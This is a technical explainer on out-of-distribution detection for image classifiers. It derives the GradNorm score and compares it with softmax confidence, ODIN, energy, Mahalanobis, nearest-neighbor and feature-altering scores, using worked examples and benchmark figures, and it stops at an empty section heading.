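# Out-of-distribution scores for image classifiers: GradNorm, its alternatives and how far they can be relied on

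## What an out-of-distribution score decides

An image classifier gives every picture a label from a fixed list of classes, even when the picture shows something that isn't on the list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying those pictures. An in-distribution (ID) input belongs to one of the classes in the classifier's training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of them. An OOD score is a number, calculated separately for each input, that should be high for ID inputs and low for OOD inputs.

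ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, shows why such a number is needed. Its classes include the triceratops but not the Tyrannosaurus. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues gathered 2,000 photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, including Tyrannosaurus, verdigris (the green crust on old copper) and the photosphere (the visible surface of the sun). ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned these pictures to its known classes with high confidence, meaning that its largest output probability was high. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures that had this effect on ResNet-50 and then chose the clear ones by hand, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary unfamiliar picture gets a confident label. But the photographs are ordinary and unedited, and they also misled networks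 that weren't used to select them.

### Logits, softmax, features and gradients

Most of a classifier's layers turn the image into a feature vector, typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The last layer turns the feature vector into one raw number per class, the logit. Write $h_i$ for the features, $W_{ij}$ for the weight that links feature $i$ to class $j$, and $b_j$ for a constant that belongs to class $j$. The logit of class $j$ is then

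$$f_j = \sum_i W_{ij}\,h_i + b_j .$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}} .$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first logit from 2 to 5 increases its probability to 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence of classifiers to softmax's fast-growing exponential. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

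Gradients come from training. A loss is a number that measures how far the softmax output lies from a target, and training adjusts the weights to bring it down. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For the usual cross-entropy loss and the weights of the last layer, the slope has a simple form:

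$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = h_i\,(p_j - t_j),$$

where $t_j$ is the target probability for class $j$. If a feature equals 2, the probability is 0.67 and the target is 1, the slope is −0.66, and a small increase in that weight would lower the loss. Nothing in the formula requires the target to be the true label. Anyone can choose a target, compute the gradient for a new image and leave the weights as they were. The size of the whole list, for instance the sum of its absolute values (the L1 norm), is then a single number for that image, which makes it a candidate for an OOD score.

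### The decision rule

Whatever the score $S(x)$ consists of, the detector compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. It accepts the input $x$ as familiar if $S(x) \ge \gamma$ and otherwise flags it as OOD (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*).

Setting $\gamma$ requires only familiar data. If $\gamma$ is the 51st-lowest score among, say, 1,000 images of known classes that were not used in training, the rule accepts 950 of them, or the customary 95%. About one familiar input in twenty can therefore be expected to raise a false alarm. We can't tell in advance how many unfamiliar inputs will slip through, because that depends on inputs nobody has yet collected.

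Some scores have settings besides the threshold, and these are often tuned on unfamiliar data. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tuned the two settings of their method, ODIN, on 1,000 images held out from each unfamiliar test set. They report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little, but users have no sample of the unfamiliar images they will encounter in practice. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) were stricter in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, and tuned on unfamiliar classes that do not appear in the test.

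### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Papers mostly report two numbers. Both are easy to work out by hand, for example from ten invented scores, five from familiar pictures and five from unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 3.8 | 1.5 |

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. The table holds 25 such pairs. The scores 9.1, 8.4 and 7.7 each beat all five unfamiliar scores, 6.2 beats four and 3.8 beats two. That makes 21 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 84%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

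Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. A result well below 50% means the score tends to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones, which often indicates a problem with the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set contained one of the classifier's own training classes. AUROC was 32.6% on that benchmark and rose to 91.1% under a corrected protocol.

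AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be badly misleading as a probability and still rank images well. For example, the digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on random noise had an AUROC of 90% on that noise when Hendrycks and Gimpel measured it, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is measured at one threshold instead of all of them. To compute it, we set $\gamma$ so that the rule accepts at least 95% of the familiar inputs, then find the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. With only five familiar inputs, 95% means all five, so $\gamma$ is 3.8. Three of the five unfamiliar inputs score above that (7.0, 5.1 and 4.0), so FPR95 is 60%. Lower is better, because the rule mistakes fewer unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones.

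The two measures can change by very different amounts. If the weakest familiar picture had scored 5.5 instead of 3.8, AUROC would rise from 84% to 92%, while FPR95 would drop from 60% to 20%, because only the unfamiliar picture that scored 7.0 would still be accepted. A handful of low-scoring familiar inputs can largely determine FPR95, so it matters which inputs those are.

Papers also differ in which class they call positive, and the choice affects FPR95. Liang and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, as in the calculation above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, as do Zhang and colleagues. FPR95 then means the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the ten-score example, catching all five unfamiliar inputs means flagging everything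 up to 7.0, including the familiar inputs at 6.2 and 3.8, so FPR95 becomes 40%. AUROC stays at 84% either way, provided the sign of the score is flipped along with the labels.

Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures are unfamiliar, and FPR95, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, is 60%. The rule flags 40 of the 100 unfamiliar pictures, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Only about one in thirteen flagged pictures is actually unfamiliar.

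### New classes and changed conditions

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. It may show a new class, such as an airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, which is called semantic shift. Or it may show a familiar class under changed conditions, such as blur, snow or a cartoon style, which is called covariate shift. No available label is right for a new class, but "dog" is still right for a blurred dog, and the classifier should produce it. Huang and colleagues propose the GradNorm score for detecting new classes only, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) here refers only to those.

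Scores do not separate new classes from changed conditions very well. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled pictures of known classes to the familiar images in their ImageNet-1K test, so that flagging one counted as an error. AUROC on the harder unfamiliar sets fell by more than 10% for most methods, and from 76.02% to 60.79% for plain softmax confidence. Results were similar on *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a test set of hand-picked new classes that avoids unnecessary changes in conditions. Many modern detectors responded more to changed conditions than to new classes, and many lost their advantage on this cleaner test. Whether such behavior is a fault depends on what the detector is for. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020), Lee and AlRegib wanted to detect corrupted images, so they counted each one detected as a success.

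Inputs from unfamiliar classes are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the known classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. For a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. They found no such division by content for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. The finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect is therefore partly true by definition on ImageNet.

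Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an input belongs to a new class. Scores based on a classifier's outputs measure whether it is uncertain between its known labels, and scores based on its features measure whether an input's features are unusual. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A score based on distances between feature vectors reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to learn what separates a cat from a dog and its features for the two overlapped. Li and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection as a whole is misspecified. That seems too strong as practical advice, since they grant that the methods get reasonable results on some benchmarks, but their argument does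 imply that a passing score shows only that an input resembles the known classes in the respects the classifier happened to learn.

Neighboring fields use much the same methods under other names. In open-set recognition, researchers usually train on some classes of a dataset and hold back the rest as unknowns (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). In anomaly detection, the training set may contain a few abnormal samples.

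### Post-hoc scores and training methods

A post-hoc score works on a finished classifier without retraining it or changing its predicted labels. It is the only option for someone who has a model but can't train another. Training methods change how the classifier learns and aim to help a score separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more cleanly.

Outlier exposure is the best-known training method that uses extra data. Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier and continued training it on known images, with the usual loss, and on a large collection of unrelated images, the outliers. For the outliers, the target was the same probability for every class, and this loss counted half as much as the usual one. The outliers shared no images with the test sets. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of very small photographs in 100 classes, outlier exposure raised the AUROC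 of softmax confidence from 73.1% to 87.9%.

Researchers dispute how far that gain carries over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a classifier of house numbers could detect emojis after exposure to natural photographs, although its AUROC was already 98% before exposure. Zhang and colleagues found that exposure helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.84% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.13% to 89.02%.

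Training methods in general did best on small datasets in that benchmark. On ImageNet-1K the best near-OOD result among them was 76.52%, against 78.17% for the best post-hoc score. Most training methods also reduced classification accuracy, usually by less than one percentage point, and a few reduced it far more.

### From softmax confidence to gradients

The work leading to GradNorm began with Hendrycks and Gimpel, who used softmax confidence as the score and set the baseline for later work. A year later, ODIN rescaled the logits and used the gradient with respect to the image to shift each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018), Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk used the gradient with respect to the weights instead. They took the predicted class as the target and interpreted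 a large gradient as a sign that the network would need major relearning. This worked about as well as existing methods. In separating handwritten digits from letters, the L1 norm of the gradient reached an AUROC of 87.22%, compared with 87.62% for softmax confidence.

Lee and AlRegib used a target that marks every class as correct, and they also expected larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a small separate detector on gradients from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which Huang and colleagues criticize as an unrealistic advantage. GradNorm uses no separate detector, and its target is an even spread over all classes. The network's output for a familiar image tends to be far from even, so the gradient should be larger for familiar inputs, the reverse of what Lee and AlRegib expected. On a network trained on ImageNet-1K, Huang and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of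 54.70% over four unfamiliar test sets, compared with 71.03% for the best earlier score they tried.

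## Scores read from a classifier's outputs and features

The main alternatives to GradNorm are also post-hoc scores. Some use only the logits, others measure distances between feature vectors, and a more recent group alters the features or the last-layer weights and then recomputes the logits. Every formula here is signed so that a higher value means a more familiar input.

### Softmax confidence and ODIN

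Softmax confidence, or the maximum softmax probability, is the largest of the class probabilities:

$$S(x) = \max_j p_j .$$

Softmax confidence needs no computation beyond the classifier's ordinary prediction and has no settings. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, which measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread over the classes. Its results rose and fell with those of softmax confidence across their tests.

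Softmax confidence fails when an unfamiliar image produces one logit well above the rest, even if all the logits are small. It also gives low scores to known images that fall between two similar classes.

ODIN changes both the softmax function and the image. It first divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_j(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_j(x)/T}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}} .$$

It then computes the gradient of the log of the largest probability with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability, and runs the classifier again:

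$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_j p_j(x;T)\right), \qquad S(x) = \max_j p_j(\tilde{x};T).$$

At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the top logit's average lead over all the others, whereas at the usual temperature of 1, its lead over the second-highest logit matters most. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for both car and truck, while an unfamiliar picture gets 5, 2, 2 and 2. Softmax confidence is 73% for the dog and 87% for the unfamiliar picture, so the unfamiliar picture wrongly scores higher. The average lead is 7 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar picture, so at a high temperature the dog scores higher, as it should. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in a real network, where the logit for dog was close to the logit for cat and far from those for vehicles.

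For small $\varepsilon$, the pixel shift raises the log of the confidence by about $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of its gradient with respect to the image. Liang and colleagues found that this norm tends to be larger for known images, so the shift raises their scores more. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

ODIN needs a gradient computation and a second run of the classifier for every image. It also needs values for $T$ and $\varepsilon$, which Liang and colleagues picked from ten temperatures and 21 shift sizes using unfamiliar images. The method helps little when the unfamiliar classes resemble the known ones. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes. ODIN lowered the network's FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% when the unfamiliar inputs came from the other 20 classes, but from 72.9% to 22.7% when they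 were cropped pictures from another dataset.

### Energy and the size of the logits

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} .$$

This score is the negative of the input's energy, as the paper defines it. The formula can include a temperature, but the default of 1 needs no tuning. When one logit is much larger than the others, the score is almost equal to that logit. Two hypothetical images show how the score differs from softmax confidence.

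| Image | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 3 | 99.2% | 10.01 |
| B | 4, −1, −3 | 99.2% | 4.01 |

The logits of image B are those of image A minus 6, which leaves softmax confidence unchanged but lowers the energy score by 6. The two scores have an exact relationship:

$$\log \max_j p_j = \max_j f_j - \log \sum_j e^{f_j} .$$

Softmax confidence therefore depends on the difference between the largest logit and the energy score, so the level they share cancels out. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. A photograph from one of those classes and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

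The energy score lowered that network's average FPR95 across six unfamiliar test sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC improved much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on pictures of textures AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

There is a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument that energy follows the probability density of the inputs because training lowers the energy of known images. The training loss depends on the softmax output, so adding 10 to every logit of a training image leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore sets the level of the logits only indirectly, and nothing forces unfamiliar images to a lower level. Energy is likely to fail on networks where this level carries little information. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet-1K. On their ResNet-50, energy averaged an FPR95 of 95.9%, against 72.0% for softmax confidence. On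 a SwinV2, which is a transformer, energy did better than softmax confidence, at 35.5% against 43.4%.

### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Scores based on outputs can also fail together. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tested several scores on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions instead of sorting them into fixed classes. With five types of bowel tissue as the known classes and other types as the unfamiliar ones, AUROC was 29.9% for softmax confidence and 43.6% for energy, both worse than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the features instead of the class outputs, reached 79.6%, but only 53.5% on tissue images from another source.

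Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this score. It requires a pass over the labeled training images to compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix for all classes,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{n:\,y_n=c} (h_n-\mu_c)(h_n-\mu_c)^{\top},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images, and $h_n$ and $y_n$ are the feature vector and label of image $n$. The covariance matrix describes how widely the features spread around their class means in each direction. A new image with feature vector $h$ then gets the score

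$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x), \qquad d_c(x) = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where known images vary little. If two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 1 in the first feature adds 0.25 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 4.

Sharing the covariance matrix between classes is partly a necessity. If a class has fewer training images than there are features, its own covariance matrix has no inverse, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, and a ResNet-18 typically has 512 features. Pooling all 50,000 images avoids this problem but assumes that features vary in the same way within every class.

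Lee and colleagues justify the method by pointing out that if each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and the clouds share a covariance matrix, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier's features need not follow this pattern, and Lee and colleagues say only that they "might" be Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports a statistical test on the features of each class that rejected a Gaussian distribution.

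Papers use the name "Mahalanobis" for more than one score. The original method could also shift the pixels, much as ODIN does, and combine distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The plain last-layer distance had an FPR95 of 45.49%, which fell to 3.58% with both additions. ODIN's was 13.45%. According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since switched to using only the features that enter the last layer.

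**Relative distance.** The plain distance often fails on unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced this to the number of directions it adds up. In a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images were clearly farther away in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions they looked like known images, but those directions made up a large part of the sum and drowned out the difference. Ren and colleagues therefore subtract a background distance:

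$$S(x) = -\min_c \left[d_c(x) - d_0(x)\right],$$

where $d_0$ uses the mean and covariance of all training features without regard to class. Directions in which the known classes do not differ add about the same amount to both distances and mostly cancel. AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08%. The correction has less to do when training has already removed the uninformative directions. Ren and colleagues took an existing vision transformer, already pretrained on other data, and trained it further on CIFAR-100. The relative version was slightly worse there, at 93.09% against 94.42%.

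**Normalized distance.** Müller and Hein identified another fault in the plain distance. In networks where the length of the feature vector, $\lVert h\rVert_2$, varies a lot within and between classes, short vectors get small distances whether the image is familiar or not. Detection got worse when they shortened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images and improved when they lengthened them. This explains why the plain distance can accept a black image, whose weak activations produce a short vector.

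To fix this, they replace $h$ with $h/\lVert h\rVert_2$ for both training and test images before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Across the 44 networks, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three networks got worse, including two whose feature lengths already varied little. Normalizing also discards any information in the feature length, so it should hurt detection when unfamiliar images differ from known ones mainly in that length.

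### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption about the shape of the classes. They normalize the feature vectors, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert_2$, store those of the training images and measure the distance from a new image to its $k$-th nearest neighbor:

$$S(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2 .$$

The method needs a value for $k$ but no labels. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose from ten candidates, and selected 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

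The main practical drawback of the nearest-neighbor score is storage. For ImageNet-1K and a network with 1,024 features, the Mahalanobis score stores class means and a covariance matrix, about two million numbers in total. The nearest-neighbor score stores 1.2 million vectors, which is about 1.2 billion numbers, or roughly five gigabytes. Searching them can still be fast, because approximate search software takes milliseconds even on much larger collections.

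On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 was 29.15% for nearest neighbors and 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the better method varied by dataset. Mahalanobis did far better on house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%) and far worse on photographs of places (83.50% against 47.84%).

Nearest-neighbor distance works best when the features of each class's images lie close together. Sun and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 11.07% after supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes different classes apart. The distance score fails for any choice of $k$ when unfamiliar images land among the known ones, as the dogs did among the cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

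### Altering features or weights before computing the output

The remaining methods change something inside the classifier, recompute the logits and apply an existing score to them, usually energy. The original classifier can still supply the predicted label.

*ReAct* (2021) introduced a method that caps the features at a level $c$:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c), \qquad \bar{f}_j = \sum_i W_{ij}\,\bar{h}_i + b_j .$$

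The cap is a percentile of the feature values on known images, such as the level that 90% of them stay below. The idea is that unfamiliar images often produce a few abnormally high features, which inflate the logits. With a weight of 1, a feature of 9 adds 9 to the logit, but only 2 if the cap is 2. A known image whose features are all below 2 keeps the same logits. ReAct needs a sample of known images, which don't have to be labelled, and adds almost no computation per image. It should fail when known images have higher peaks in their features than unfamiliar ones, because the cap then lowers the known images' scores more.

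DICE leaves the features alone and removes weights from the last layer. It estimates from known images how much each weight contributes to the logits, keeps the largest contributions and sets the other weights to zero:

$$\tilde{W} = W \odot M ,$$

where $M$ holds a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to drop, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This prevents an unfamiliar image from building up a large logit through many weights that hardly matter for known images. The user must choose how many weights to keep. If known images rely on many small contributions, DICE removes useful evidence along with the noise.

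RankFeat, which Song, Sebe and Wang proposed in 2022, works at an earlier point in the network. Convolutional networks such as ResNet produce a grid of features and then average it into a single vector. RankFeat arranges the grid as a matrix $X$, with a row for each feature and a column for each position in the image. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and RankFeat subtracts the strongest:

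$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top},$$

where $s_1$ is the largest singular value, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are its singular vectors. The network then continues from $X'$ to the logits. The method assumes that the strongest pattern is more dominant in unfamiliar images and inflates their logits. It needs no training images, but the user must choose the layer, and each image requires the decomposition or an approximation of it. Where the strongest pattern carries the evidence for a known class, subtracting it does harm.

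Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep only the order of the features. They sort the feature vector of each known image by size and average the sorted vectors into a reference profile $m$. For a new image, the largest feature takes the largest value in the profile, the next largest takes the next value, and so on:

$$\bar{h}_{\pi(r)} = m_r ,$$

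where $\pi(r)$ is the position of the $r$-th largest feature. With a profile of 5, 2 and 1, the features 0.5, 9 and 3 become 1, 5 and 2. All images end up with the same set of numbers in different places, so their logits can differ only because of the arrangement.

Ranked activation shift has no settings to tune, and a small set of unlabeled known images is enough to build the profile. It barely changed the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, from 76.17% to 76.04%. It should perform worse where the size of the features helped to distinguish known from unknown images. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered the AUROC of the energy score by 2.97 percentage points for house numbers and 1.95 for handwritten digits.

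### Why altered features depend on the network

ReAct assumes that a network's strongest features are higher for unfamiliar images than for known ones. Guglielmo and Masana found that this was true of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, where ReAct raised the AUROC of the energy score from 84.03% to 87.15%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the strongest features were lower for unfamiliar images, and ReAct reduced AUROC from 90.00% to 89.31%.

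ReAct can have opposite effects even on networks with the same architecture. It lowered the FPR95 of energy from 50.46% to 42.46% on Guglielmo and Masana's ResNet-50, but raised it from 95.9% to 99.4% on Müller and Hein's ResNet-50, with the same five unfamiliar datasets. The second network was trained differently and classified more accurately (80.9%). The training probably explains most of the contrast, although the two teams may also have set ReAct's cap differently.

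Negative features cause a more basic problem. Many older networks end with a step that sets negative features to zero, but many newer ones don't. SCALE, a relative of ReAct, multiplies all features by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the largest ones. For the features 4, 3, 2 and 1, counting the top two as the largest, $r$ is 10/7 and the multiplier is about 4.2. For 4, 3, −2 and −4, the top two are the same, but $r$ is 1/7 and the multiplier drops to about 1.2. With negative features, the ratio no longer measures how concentrated the features are. ASH-S multiplies the largest features by the same factor and sets the rest to zero. On ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with negative features, it cut the energy score's AUROC from 59.36% to 26.86%. The damage isn't uniform, since SCALE raised the AUROC to 65.22% on the same network.

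DICE also varied, raising AUROC from 72.35% to 75.53% on a vision transformer but lowering it from 76.76% to 43.32% on EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network. Ranked activation shift improved on plain energy in all eight combinations of dataset and network that Guglielmo and Masana tried, which suggests that it depends less on a particular pattern. But other altered-feature methods, tuned on unfamiliar images, had a higher AUROC in three of the eight.

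Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that properties of the trained features partly predict which scores will be competitive. These properties include how tightly each class clusters and how well the class means line up with the last-layer weights. They fitted a predictor on one network design and used it to shortlist scores for another, without using any unfamiliar images for the new network. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. A user who knows which score did well on a published ResNet-50 therefore still has to check it on their own network.

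| Family | Score | Computed from | Known images needed, besides those for the threshold | Settings | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Softmax confidence | Logits | None | None | None |
| Output | ODIN | Logits and the gradient with respect to the image | None | Temperature and pixel shift, usually tuned on unfamiliar images | A gradient and a second run per image |
| Output | Energy | Logits | None | None at the default temperature | None |
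| Feature | Mahalanobis: plain, relative or normalized | Features | Labeled training images | None in the last-layer version | A pass over the training set and one distance per class |
| Feature | Nearest neighbor | Normalized features | Training images, without labels | Number of neighbors | Storing and searching the training features |
| Altered | ReAct | Capped features, then logits | A sample, without labels | Percentile for the cap | Very small |
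| Altered | DICE | Features and a reduced set of last-layer weights, then logits | A sample, without labels | Share of weights to keep | Very small |
| Altered | RankFeat | Feature grid without its strongest pattern, then logits | None | Choice of layer | A matrix decomposition per image |
| Altered | Ranked activation shift | Order of the features, then logits | A small sample, without labels | None | Sorting the features of each image |

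## Computing the GradNorm score

GradNorm uses both the features and the class probabilities, whereas most of the scores described so far use only one of them. Huang and colleagues defined it as the size of a gradient, which for the last layer of a classifier reduces to the product of two simple sums. The score requires only a trained classifier and the image. It has no settings to tune, and the user needs known images only to set the threshold.

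### From the forward pass to the score

The classifier first processes the image as usual, which gives a feature vector $h$, the logits and the softmax probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The next step compares these probabilities with a uniform distribution $u$, which assigns $1/C$ to every class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = \sum_j \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{1/C}{p_j} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_j \log p_j - \log C .$$

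The divergence is zero if the classifier spreads its probability evenly, and large if most classes get almost none. Since $\log C$ doesn't depend on the weights, it has no effect on the gradient. The remaining term is the usual cross-entropy loss, with a target of $1/C$ for every class instead of the true label.

The third step computes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last-layer weights. Averaging the training-loss gradients for all $C$ possible labels would give the same result, which is why the method doesn't need to know the right label. The last step adds up the absolute values of the slopes, one for each pair of feature and class:

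$$S(x) = \sum_i\sum_j \left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| .$$

### The closed form

With $t_j = 1/C$ in the cross-entropy slope $h_i(p_j - t_j)$, the double sum splits into two factors:

$$S(x) = \sum_i\sum_j |h_i|\left|p_j-\tfrac{1}{C}\right| = \underbrace{\sum_i |h_i|}_{U}\;\underbrace{\sum_j\left|p_j-\tfrac{1}{C}\right|}_{V} .$$

$U$ is the L1 norm of the feature vector, and $V$ measures how far the output is from uniform. A program can therefore get the score by running the classifier once and multiplying two sums, without computing any gradients.

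Papers scale $V$ differently. Huang and colleagues multiply each term by $C$ and divide the final product by $C$, which gives the same score. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022), which disputes that the gradient itself matters, uses half the sum. This is the total variation distance between the output and the uniform distribution. With four classes, a $V$ of 1.32 would therefore be 5.28 in the first paper and 0.66 in the second.

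$V$ lies between 0 and $2(1-1/C)$. When there are many classes, it is almost the same whether the classifier gives all the probability to one class or splits it between a few. With 1,000 classes, $V$ is 1.998 if one class gets all the probability and 1.996 if two classes get half each, while softmax confidence falls from 100% to 50%. Even an equal split between 100 classes gives 1.8. On ImageNet-1K, GradNorm therefore hardly penalizes an in-distribution image when the classifier is split between two similar dog breeds, whereas softmax confidence does penalize it. $V$ drops substantially only when the classifier spreads its probability over a large share of the classes.

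### A worked example with four classes

Take a classifier with four classes and three hypothetical images.

| Image | U | Probabilities | V | GradNorm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.32 | 13.2 |
| B | 6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.32 | 2.64 |

For image A, the probabilities differ from 0.25 by 0.66 for the first class and by −0.22 for each of the others, so $V$ is 0.66 + 3 × 0.22 = 1.32. The full gradient gives the same score. Suppose image A has features 4, 3, 2 and 1. The slopes for the first feature are 4 × 0.66 = 2.64 for the first class and 4 × (−0.22) = −0.88 for each of the other three, and their absolute values add to 5.28. The remaining features contribute 3.96, 2.64 and 1.32, for a total of 13.2.

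Softmax confidence is 91% for both A and C, but A's GradNorm score is five times as high as C's because A has stronger features. C scores barely above B, an image the classifier is unsure about. If C is unfamiliar, its low score is an improvement on softmax confidence. If C is a familiar picture that produces weak features, the detector is likely to raise a false alarm.

Unlike the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores, GradNorm doesn't compare an image's features with those of the training images. An unfamiliar image with large features and a confident output therefore passes as in-distribution. If it has a $U$ of 10 and the same probabilities as image A, it scores 13.2, whatever it shows.

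Larger features also raise the score in two ways. They increase $U$ directly, and they usually increase $V$ because they tend to produce larger logits and so a more confident output. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 and no constants $b_j$, doubling every feature doubles $U$ and raises $V$ from 0.66 to 1.07, so the score more than triples. This helps if familiar images have larger features than unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar images instead have the high peaks that ReAct assumes, and these are large enough to raise the feature total, $U$ raises their GradNorm scores when they should be lower.

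### Why the target is uniform

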